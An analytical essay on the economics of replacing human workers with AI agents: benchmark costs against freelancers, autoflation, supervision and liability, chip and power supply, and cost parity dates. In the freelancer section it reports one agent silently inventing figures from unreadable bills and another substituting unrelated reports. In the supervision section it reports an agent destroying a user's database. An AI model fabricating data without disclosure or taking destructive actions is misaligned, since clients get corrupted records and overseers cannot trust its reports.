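Swan AI, a start-up, comes closer to actually replacing workers with AI. Its chief executive, Amos Bar-Joseph, boasted about the size of his Anthropic bill and said the company was "scaling with intelligence, not headcount". Testing that claim would require comparing Swan AI with a similar company that hired people for the same work.

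According to Tech Brew, Goldman Sachs found that some software companies spend the equivalent of about 10% of their engineering labour costs on AI. Such a company breaks even if AI raises its engineers' output by about 10%. Tech Brew also mentions a Claude invoice of $113,000 a month, which would pay for between five and six engineers at $120 an hour. That is a lot for a company with four employees, but it would be a very small share of costs at one with a thousand programmers.

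Spending on AI could keep growing even as prices fall. Angelo reports that Goldman Sachs forecasts agents could increase token use 24-fold by 2030, and that Gartner, a research firm, forecasts the cost of running a very large model will fall by nearly 90% between 2025 and 2030. If both were right and customers received the whole saving, spending on tokens would still rise about 2.4-fold. Gartner expects AI providers to keep some of the saving, in which case spending would rise more.

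A change in how providers charge could also raise bills. Keith Lee, a professor of AI and finance quoted by Rogelberg in *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees’* (2026), says that flat subscription fees may not cover the cost of serving heavy users. He expects providers to start charging by use. Heavy users would then pay more for the same amount of computing.

### A comparison with freelancers

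In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared people and AI agents on 16 tasks, including analysing attendance records, predicting share prices and designing a logo. They hired three freelancers for each task through Upwork, an online marketplace, and let them use any software they liked, including AI. Four agents then did the same tasks, and programs checked the results from both groups at several stages.

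The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 per task with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. But the four agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

Failures alone don't remove the agents' cost advantage. If the 49.5% gap in success rates is relative, the worst agent succeeded about half as often as a person. At $2.39 an attempt, it would cost $4.73 to match the successful work a freelancer does for $24.79. If the gap is in percentage points, and freelancers succeeded 80% of the time, each success would cost $7.84 with the agent and $31 with a freelancer. Both calculations may understate the agents' cost, because the scoring programs gave credit for intermediate stages and a client may have no use for a half-finished spreadsheet.

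Checking affects the total cost more. An agent that succeeds half as often as a person saves money only if its fee plus the check costs less than about half the freelancer's price, which leaves roughly $10 for the check. That pays for about nine minutes of a reviewer's time at $65 an hour. In GDPval, a review cost about 24% as much as doing the task by hand. At that ratio, a check would cost $5.90 here and a successful result about $16.40, a third less than a freelancer charges.

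Some of the agents' failures were also hard to spot. One agent couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. To find the error, someone would have to read the bills again, which is most of the original job. Another agent couldn't extract figures from the company reports it had received, so it searched the web for other reports to use instead.

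Wang and colleagues also looked at freelancers who used AI. Those who used it for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who handed it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the result. The evidence for the slowdown is weak because only about 12 of the 48 freelancers used AI, and only about three of those handed over whole tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, people who did so also tended to have less expertise, so they might have been slower anyway.

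If software can check the answers, AI can be much cheaper than people despite frequent mistakes. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight small tasks from economics experiments, such as adding numbers and completing a sudoku. GPT-5.4 answered 82.5% correctly, and 20 attempts at a task cost less than 25 cents on average. A person paid a typical 25 cents per correct answer would earn about $4.13 for the same number of correct answers. A wrong answer in such an experiment only forfeits the 25 cents, but a wrong figure in a company's accounts can cost far more than the fee for producing it.

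### Autoflation

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The average project cost $632.60 and took a professional 28.9 hours, but half cost $200 or less. The agent receives the client's brief and files. Three reviewers compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is judged acceptable.

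Mazeika and colleagues also define a measure of savings, which they call autoflation. It is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing the whole set of projects:

$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \min(H_i, A_i)}{\sum_i H_i}$$

*H* is what the freelancer charged for a project, and *A* is the lowest cost at which any tested agent produced acceptable work. If none did, *A* is infinite, so the formula uses the freelancer's price and the saving is zero. The table gives an example with three projects.

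| Project | Freelancer's price | Best AI attempt | Lowest cost of acceptable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | Acceptable, for $10 | $10 |
| Interactive chart | $200 | Acceptable, for $250 | $200 |
| Animation | $700 | Unacceptable, for $50 | $700 |

The total falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%, although the automation rate is 67%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard, describes a related measure called cost savings, which averages the percentage saved on each project. Cost savings would be 30% in the example because the average gives the logo as much weight as the animation, so autoflation is the better guide to a client's spending.

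When Mazeika and colleagues published the benchmark, the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5% of them. Freelancers had charged $1,720 for those six, out of $143,991 for the whole set, so using Manus could have saved at most 1.2% even if it had been free. The projects completed by any of the tested agents add up to at most $6,626, a total that counts a project once for each agent that completed it, so autoflation was at most 4.6%.

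Scores had risen a good deal by July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports an automation rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that an earlier figure of 16.1% covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the U.S. government had restricted access to the model.

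A client who tries the AI once and hires a freelancer if it fails breaks even when the attempt costs the automation rate times the freelancer's price. That cost includes the model's fee and checking the work. The table assumes the AI is as likely to succeed on expensive projects as on cheap ones.

| Model | Automation rate | Spending limit in the test | Break-even, average project | Break-even, $200 project |
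|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $100 | $32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $53 | $17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $40 | $12.50 |

The limits are the most the test allowed per project, and most attempts cost less. Still, they are close enough to the break-even amounts to show that the cost of failed attempts matters, and autoflation leaves it out. Suppose a client has 100 projects that would each cost $632.60 with a freelancer, and every attempt with Fable 5 costs $150. About 16 of the results are acceptable. Autoflation is 12%, because the formula counts the cost of only those 16 attempts. But the client also has to pay for the other 84 attempts and then hire freelancers for those projects, which brings the total to 8% more than hiring freelancers for everything. At $50 an attempt, the client would save 8%.

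Neither result includes the cost of checking the AI's work. In the original tests, reviewers took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge a project, and they had the professional's version for comparison, which a client deciding whether to hire a professional wouldn't have. The break-even amounts may also be too high, since the six projects that Manus completed had cost an average of only $287. If the projects Fable 5 completed were equally cheap, its break-even spending would be about $45.

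The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human reviewers with an AI judge. The judge approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while the human reviewers had approved 6.25%, so at least 65% of what the judge approved was unacceptable. GPT-5.5 had given one client an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was misshapen. A reviewer has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, and current agents still use such software poorly.

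An agent's success rate on these projects also didn't fall as the projects took professionals longer. Agents failed at some jobs that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. So the break-even lengths calculated from METR's time horizons don't apply to this kind of work.

### Newer models at very different prices

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work in the autumn of 2026, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). This doesn't mean they could save Epoch AI 65% of its wages, because if a research plan has a sound structure but addresses the wrong question, someone may have to start again. Epoch AI later tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2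 Astra, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

The price of an attempt depends heavily on the model. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). OpenAI stands to gain from this comparison. It ran Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, and the two scores cover slightly different sets of tasks.

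Even if the true difference were fivefold instead of twentyfold, one model could cost more than a person while another did the same job for less. Suppose a person charges $100 for a task, and checking a model's work costs $20 per attempt. If both models succeed half the time, an acceptable result costs $140 on average from a model that costs $50 per attempt, and $60 from one that costs $10. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". A company that uses the most expensive model for everything can therefore spend a lot without learning much about the cheapest way to replace a person.

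### Fixed costs and partial automation

Before general-purpose models became common, a company often had to build a separate AI system for each task. A 2024 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that automation was economically viable for 23% of the wages that employers pay for vision tasks. Rogelberg incorrectly cites this as 23% of roles where vision is a primary part of the work. An inspector who earns $50,000 and spends a tenth of her time looking for faults adds $5,000 to the wages paid for vision tasks, and automating that part would leave nine-tenths of her job.

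For the other 77%, automation would cost more than it saved, mainly because of the fixed cost of a vision system. A company with one inspector needs much the same system as a company with a hundred, but would save far less in wages.

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, extended this approach to systems that do only part of a task. In their model, a company chooses how accurate its AI should be and pays people to do the rest:

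$$\text{total cost} = \text{cost of the AI} + \text{labour cost} \times (1 - \text{share of work saved})$$

More accurate AI saves more work, but each improvement costs more than the last because it takes ever more data and computing. Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to calculate how much work AI saves. An inspector choosing between eight equally likely faults faces log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. If the AI narrows the choice to two equally likely faults, one bit remains. If the time a decision takes is proportional to the uncertainty, the AI has saved two-thirds of the inspector's time.

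The next table uses made-up numbers for a task that costs a company $100,000 a year in labour. Nearly all of the AI's cost is development, so ten companies with the same task can split that cost.

| Accuracy | Work saved | Cost of the AI | Total cost, one company | Total cost each, ten companies sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | 50% | $15,000 | $65,000 | $51,500 |
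| 90% | 70% | $25,000 | $55,000 | $32,500 |
| 95% | 80% | $40,000 | $60,000 | $24,000 |
| 99% | 95% | $90,000 | $95,000 | $14,000 |
| 99.9% | 100% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |

A company that pays for its own system should stop at 90% accuracy and keep people for 30% of the work. If ten companies share a system, they should choose 99% accuracy and keep people for 5% of the work. Full automation isn't the cheapest choice in either case, but it would be if enough companies shared the cost.

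Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 American vision tasks in 263 occupations, and asked 3,778 workers and other experts how accurate the work had to be. They found that individual firms would gain from automating work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The percentage would be much higher if all firms shared each system. The 11% and the earlier 23% come from different models, so the difference isn't evidence that automation became less worthwhile between 2024 and 2026.

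General-purpose models remove part of the fixed cost because millions of customers share the cost of developing them. An off-the-shelf model is good enough for some tasks, but Li and colleagues say that many others still need extra data, training or a larger model before a company can rely on the results. Their evidence comes from fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), so it may overstate the cost when a general model needs only written instructions.

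A company also has to connect an AI model to its records, decide what the model may change, and test it on past cases. Suppose this costs $50,000, and the AI then saves $20 for each hour of human work it replaces, after subtracting fees and the cost of checking its work. The company recovers the $50,000 once the AI has replaced 2,500 hours of work. That takes a little over six weeks if ten people were doing the task full time, but 25 years if the task took only 100 hours a year.

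General AI would lower these costs further, since writing and testing connections between programs is cognitive work. People would still have to do some of the set-up, because an AI can't give itself access to the payroll and may have to ask staff about rules that nobody has written down.

### Supervision, errors and liability

The cost of supervision depends on how the AI fails. In the original Remote Labor Index tests, 17.6% of the agents' deliverables had corrupt or unusable files, which a client can reject in moments. 45.6% were of poor quality, and 14.8% had inconsistencies between files. A client may have to compare several drawings of a house before noticing that the windows are in different places. Better models probably produce fewer broken files, so the remaining failures could take longer to find.

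Some mistakes do damage before anyone can catch them. Rogelberg mentions an engineer who said that an AI agent destroyed his database. Suppose an agent makes a mistake that costs $50,000 once in every 1,000 tasks, and a person makes the same mistake half as often. The agent's extra mistakes then cost an average of $25 a task, far more than the 94 cents or $2.39 a task that OpenHands cost. A company could limit the damage by not letting the agent delete anything, but a person would then have to do that part of the work.

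Liability determines who pays for such mistakes. A freelancer who delivers a faulty floor plan may have to correct it for free or compensate the client. If an employee and an AI model produced the plan together, the employer may have to bear the whole loss. The employer could insure against that loss, which would add the premium to the price of using AI. For work where mistakes are rare but ruinous, such as checking a bridge design, the premium could matter more than the price of the tokens or the wage.

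### Whether firms are saving money

Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the layoff tracker Challenger, Gray & Christmas (cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*). If each job cost $100,000 a year, those employers would save $10 billion a year in pay, less than 0.1% of the $15.8 trillion that American employees received in 2025.

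These are the companies' own explanations, and some cuts they attribute to AI may have other causes. According to Tech Brew, Block, a payments company, and several Wall Street banks said they were moving money from staff to computing to replace workers. Meta, which planned to lay off about 8,000 people in April 2026, instead said the cuts would help to "offset the other investments we're making". A company can cut staff to pay for data centres whether or not AI can do their work.

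The total could also be too low, because a company that stops hiring when its agents do the extra work saves on wages without announcing job cuts. Rogelberg reported in April that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, had found no widespread evidence of AI displacing jobs, but a small effect could be hard to see in data for the whole economy.

An employer can cut its payroll by using AI and still end up worse off. Suppose a department with a $10 million payroll cuts it by 10%, saving $1 million. It then spends $700,000 on AI, and its remaining employees divert $500,000 worth of their time from other work to checking and repairs. The department is $200,000 worse off unless its output rises. A company could test whether agents save money by giving them to randomly chosen teams and comparing the cost of each finished piece of work with that of the other teams, including fees, checking and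 repairs.

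## How cost affects the date of transformative AI

General AI could exist for years before most employers could afford it, and a shortage of chips could delay wide use for years after that. Three dates therefore matter. The working date is when a developer has a system that can do nearly all cognitive work, whatever it costs to run. The parity date is when the system becomes cheaper than people for most of that work. The supply date is when there are enough chips and electricity to use it across the economy.

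People often use evidence about one date to argue about another. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast a 0.4% chance of cheap AI and robots in bulk by 2043, which is a forecast about the supply date. Without their steps for running cost, robots, and chip and power production, their numbers give a 9% chance that general AI will exist by then at any price. Quoting the 0.4% as the chance that general AI will exist by 2043 therefore understates their forecast more than twentyfold.

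It is a mistake to assume that the economy has changed once an AI system works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor unaided. His forecast sets no limit on cost and covers only one kind of work. A shortage of power stations does not count against it, since a single laboratory could run one such system on chips it already has.

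Other forecasts already include part of the delay. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked researchers about machines that were already cheaper than people, and they gave even odds of such machines by 2047. That date therefore includes the time needed for costs to fall to the human level. The panel in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* could count a system that costs five times as much as a person, which would still take a year to match human cost if costs fall fivefold a year.

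### From a working system to parity

Suppose the first general AI costs $6,000 to do the work an employer gets from a person in an hour for $60, so it is 100 times as expensive. By the earlier formula, it would match the person's cost in about 2.9 years if its cost falls fivefold a year, and in two years if its cost falls tenfold a year. Even a system that starts out 10,000 times as expensive as a person would take about 5.7 years at the fivefold rate.

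If costs fall fivefold a year, a tenfold error in the starting price moves the parity date by 1.4 years. A very high first price is therefore weak evidence for a late parity date. The rate of decline matters much more. This calculation assumes that the rate stays constant and that nothing else changes. The table shows the effect of relaxing those assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the $6,000 example | Years to parity |
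|---|---|
| None: the whole cost falls fivefold a year | 2.9 |
| A person also checks the work, for $20 per hour of work done | 3.1 |
| AI takes other jobs and the wage falls by half | 3.3 |
| A chip shortage triples the rent on computing | 3.5 |
| Cost falls fivefold a year for two years, then 1.7-fold | 4.6 |
| Checking costs $60 or more per hour of work done | never |

Chip rents have begun to rise, though the rise is small so far. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts it at about 30% this year, which would delay parity by two months in the example. A slowdown in the decline of AI prices is more worrying, because the measured declines are all for abilities that models already have, and nobody can yet measure how quickly the price of general AI falls.

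AI would also reach cost parity with human workers at different times in different countries. By the estimates above, labour costs roughly $34 an hour in Finland and 78 cents in Nigeria. If a system had the same price worldwide and its cost fell fivefold a year, it would undercut the average Finnish worker about 2.3 years before the average Nigerian one. The gap would be smaller if local workers checked the system's output, because Nigerian reviewers cost less too.

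### From parity to enough chips

The number of AI workers that can run at once depends on how many chips there are and how much computing each worker needs:

$$\text{AI workers} = \frac{\text{chips} \times \text{useful FLOP/s per chip}}{\text{FLOP/s per worker}}$$

Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does twice as many operations a second as an H100 counts as two. It estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity has since grown 2.6-fold a year. At that pace, the total would be roughly 50 million by the end of 2026.

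These totals are approximate. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5-fold in either direction, and the H100-equivalent measures a chip's peak performance. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure of 10^15 useful FLOP/s per chip assumes that chips run at about half their peak.

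By the higher of the two guesses above, a quarter of the world's workers, or 900 million people, have cognitive jobs. An AI that never stops works 8,760 hours a year against a person's 2,000, so about 205 million AI workers could cover the same hours. The last two columns of the table are based on 50 million chips at the end of 2026, assuming the total grows 2.5-fold a year. The electricity figures are based on OpenAI's 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, assuming chips do a third more work per watt each year, the recent rate for OpenAI's chips.

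| FLOP/s per worker | AI workers on 20 million chips | On 50 million chips | Years until chips cover 900 million people's hours | Electricity needed by then, compared with all the world generates now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 200 million | 500 million | 0 | – |
| 10^15 | 20 million | 50 million | 1.5 | 3% |
| 10^16 | 2 million | 5 million | 4.1 | 15% |
| 10^18 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 9.1 | 3.6 times |
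| 10^20 | 200 | 500 | 14.1 | 85 times |

The supply date depends almost entirely on how much computing each AI worker needs. If each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the date could come within two years of the end of 2026. If each needs 10^20, the lower of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's brain estimates, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could run only 200 workers, and electricity would run out long before the 14 years had passed. Better software can help as much as more factories can. Cutting the computing each worker needs tenfold lets the same chips run ten times as many workers, which saves about two and a half years of growth in chips.

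The table generously assumes that every chip runs AI workers, but developers also need chips for research and training. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If everyone did the same, there would be half as many AI workers, and growth in the chip supply would take another nine months to make up the difference.

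An estimate based on tokens falls near the top of the table. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) compares the tokens that AI models process in a day with the number a person effectively processes by reading, thinking and writing. Epoch AI gives 7 million digital workers as one estimate from this work. If they ran on half of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of the year, each used about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, matching the figure calculated above from GPT-5's fees. The match is partly luck, because OpenAI had fewer chips when the article came out in October, and the article's summary puts the number of workers in the tens of millions. Both figures apply only to tasks that models can already do.

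Some forecasts hold only if each AI worker uses even less computing. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing, which is equivalent to 50 million people thinking without sleep. If OpenAI's computing grew fourfold a year for two more years, it would have about 27 million H100-equivalents. Dividing 6% of that among 50 million workers would give each about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, roughly a thirtieth of Cotra's starting figure for the brain. AI 2027 assumes that algorithms will become much more efficient first.

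### What limits the supply of chips

The 2.5-fold growth in the table is an extrapolation, and it may not last. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when developers rushed to buy H100s, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant.

Processor factories, memory and packaging can all limit the supply of AI chips. Each chip needs stacks of very fast memory, which a manufacturer joins to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* names packaging and memory, not the processors themselves, as the bottlenecks of 2025. Memory matters particularly for agents, which have to keep a lot of text at hand while they work. When Epoch AI allowed for memory and the connections between chips, it found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in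 a year, while the capacity for plain arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. A count of FLOP/s may therefore understate how quickly the supply of AI workers is growing.

Electricity supply looks manageable in the upper rows of the table. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power needed for that many chips at more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. By July 2026 AI was drawing tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Local opposition can still delay construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion in cancelled projects over three years. That $85 billion is about a tenth of what the largest builders plan to spend in 2026 alone, so opposition has slowed construction in particular places more than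 overall.

Money may run short sooner. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Their computing can grow faster than the industry's for a while if they take a larger share, as OpenAI did when it quadrupled its computing in each of the two previous years. If they start at 20% and their computing grows a third faster than the world total, they will have about 80% within five years and will be unable to outgrow the industry for much longer.

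After that, fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $16 trillion in 2031, a tenth of the world output the IMF projects for that year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy. If spending stayed flat, progress would continue because new chips would keep adding to the stock, but the supply date would be later.

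### How forecasting models decide what gets spent

A forecast of when developers can afford general AI needs an assumption about how much they will spend. In her 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative model and asked when someone could buy that much. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of American GDP. She also assumed that chips and algorithms would improve in the meantime.

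Under this rule, spending depends on the year and the size of the economy but not on what AI earns. If a commercial success persuaded investors to put in ten times as much, spending would reach each level 6.6 years earlier than the rule predicts. Disappointing early products would delay it. The rule covers only training, so it helps estimate the working date but not whether anyone could afford to run the resulting system.

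In Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), investors spend more on AI as it takes over a growing share of cognitive tasks. AI also does more of the research on software and chips, so both improve faster. Davidson counts a task as automatable only if handing it to AI would be profitable and would take an organisation less than a year, which makes his dates much closer to parity dates than Cotra's are. There must also be enough chips to run AI on each task as well as to train it. His median estimate was that AI would go from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years.

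GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, calculates how much investment in AI would leave people best off over time. Spending on chips and research reduces consumption today, but it automates more tasks and raises output later. The model's standard settings call for far more investment than companies were making. The gap could mean that investors are too timid, or that the model leaves out good reasons for caution, such as uncertainty about whether general AI will work. GATE calculates investment as if the investor knew how the economy works, which real investors don't.

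Davidson and three economists have since written a general theory of such feedback, and Cunningham and colleagues build on it. In the economic loop, better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips are used to make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling the computing used for training adds about 4.5 points.

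A developer that wants to double its training compute in a year can get part of the increase from better chips. If a dollar buys 27% more computing than it did a year ago, the developer has to spend 57% more. It can fund this from revenue as long as a model that scores 4.5 points higher brings in 57% more. If the model brings in only 30% more, investors have to supply the difference.

The loop is working for individual companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year, though outside investors still pay for much of the spending. There is little sign of the loop yet in the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three, which is too little to pay for many doublings.

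### When an expensive system is worth running

General AI could matter before the parity date if someone used it for work worth far more than a wage. AI research is the obvious candidate. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, so an idea that made its computing 1% more efficient would be worth about $500 million a year.

Suppose an AI that costs $6,000 an hour could find such an idea in 1,000 hours, for $6 million. The idea is worth more than 80 times that in its first year. But if a researcher paid $150 an hour could find it in the same number of hours, the company would hire the researcher for $150,000 instead, however much the idea is worth.

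The AI might still have an advantage in speed. It could work through 1,000 hours in six weeks, whereas a researcher would need six months. If the idea is worth $500 million a year, getting it 20 weeks sooner is worth about $190 million. Four researchers could also finish in six weeks if the company could find them and they could divide the work. The case for using costly AI is therefore strongest where work is hard to divide, where good researchers are scarce, or where the AI produces ideas that people don't.

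AI companies are already spending heavily on AI for their own research. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. That is $75 an hour over an eight-hour day, which is comparable to many professionals' pay. Willison guesses that spending jumped in late July because staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI evidently expects the work to be worth the money, but the chart doesn't measure how much of the work succeeds.

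There is a limit to how expensive such a system can be. If each AI researcher needed 10^20 FLOP/s, a laboratory with a tenth of the world's 20 million chips could run 20 of them. Twenty researchers of ordinary ability would make no noticeable difference to a company that employs thousands, even if they worked around the clock. To make one, they would have to be far better than any person. At 10^17 FLOP/s each, the same laboratory could run 20,000, and ordinary ability might be enough.

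Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that AI researchers would compete for those chips with the experiments that test their ideas. It argues that a laboratory should run no copies of an AI whose ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, but such an AI could still be useful as an assistant. Suppose a researcher's experiments use 500 chips and an AI assistant needs five of them. The assistant takes away 1% of the experiments, so it is worth having if it makes the rest more than about 1% more useful, for instance by catching mistakes before a run begins.

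The objection is much stronger for an AI that needs thousands of chips. Experiments are a large part of the cost of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. OpenAI has nevertheless shifted chips towards AI assistance. In July 2026 it said the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the share.

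### Whether AI research can bring down its own cost

If costly AI finds ways to make AI cheaper, the parity date moves closer, and the savings from each improvement could pay for the search for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this process could keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or computing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Even if AI did all the research, progress could slow down if good ideas became harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them.

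Their condition multiplies the strength of each link in the loop:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{gain in research effort per point} \times 6.5 > 1$$

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the effort that goes into improving it. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level, has been tripling each year. The number of researchers and the amount of experimental computing have also been tripling, so the return is about 1. A model gains 6.5 points on the index when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

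To see how close AI is to this threshold of 15% per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies hadn't established that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Averaging 15% would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

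The comparison is less reliable than it looks because the threshold depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates, and the table applies their formula to each.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain per point needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (the figure they use) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

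The 9% figure is almost certainly too high, though with the highest estimate it would already be enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain behind it is very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold, or 2–4% per point over 16 points. Faster engineers also speed up only part of the research. By one estimate, salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If engineers' work counts for a third of research effort, even the fourfold gain comes to only about 3% per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

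But an average over 16 points could hide a recent surge. If engineers became only 1.3 times as productive over the first ten points, the rest of the fourfold gain came with the last six. Each of those six would then have been worth about 21%, or 6% after allowing for the engineers' share of research, which is close to the lowest threshold. In METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

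A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still bring costs down faster. At 3% per point, each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency eventually leads to another 0.2%, then a further 0.04%, and so on, for a total of about 1.25%. If better algorithms alone would have cut costs threefold a year, the loop would raise that to about 3.9-fold. An overall fall of fivefold a year would become 6.5-fold, and a system that started out 100 times too expensive would reach parity after about 2.5 years instead of 2.9. This assumes that more efficient training makes models cheaper to run to the same extent, which is plausible if developers use the savings to train smaller models for longer.

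Agents may also exhaust the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. Some improvements have a ceiling. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no agent can make it more than twice as fast. And if training consists of two processes that each take half the computing, reducing one of them by a factor of 100 cuts the total by just under half. The other process then takes nearly all of the remaining computing, so progress stalls unless AI can improve it too.

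Better algorithms may not help until more chips are available. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others which found that recent algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large training runs. In an extreme case, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could keep discovering better methods and gain nothing from most of them until it bought more hardware. The cost-cutting loop would then have to wait for the economic loop, which is limited by how quickly factories and power stations can be built. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest another explanation for the finding, that researchers found methods suited to large runs because they were planning larger runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for different methods.

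Finally, the loop could speed up AI research without doing much for other work. Agents learn most easily from tasks that a program can check, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than abilities in general. Programming and parts of mathematics could then reach parity years before jobs in which success is hard to measure, such as managing a hospital ward or negotiating a contract. Narrow progress could still spread if an agent trying to raise a benchmark score came across a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples. That method would help an AI accountant learn a new client's unwritten rules as much as it would help an AI programmer.
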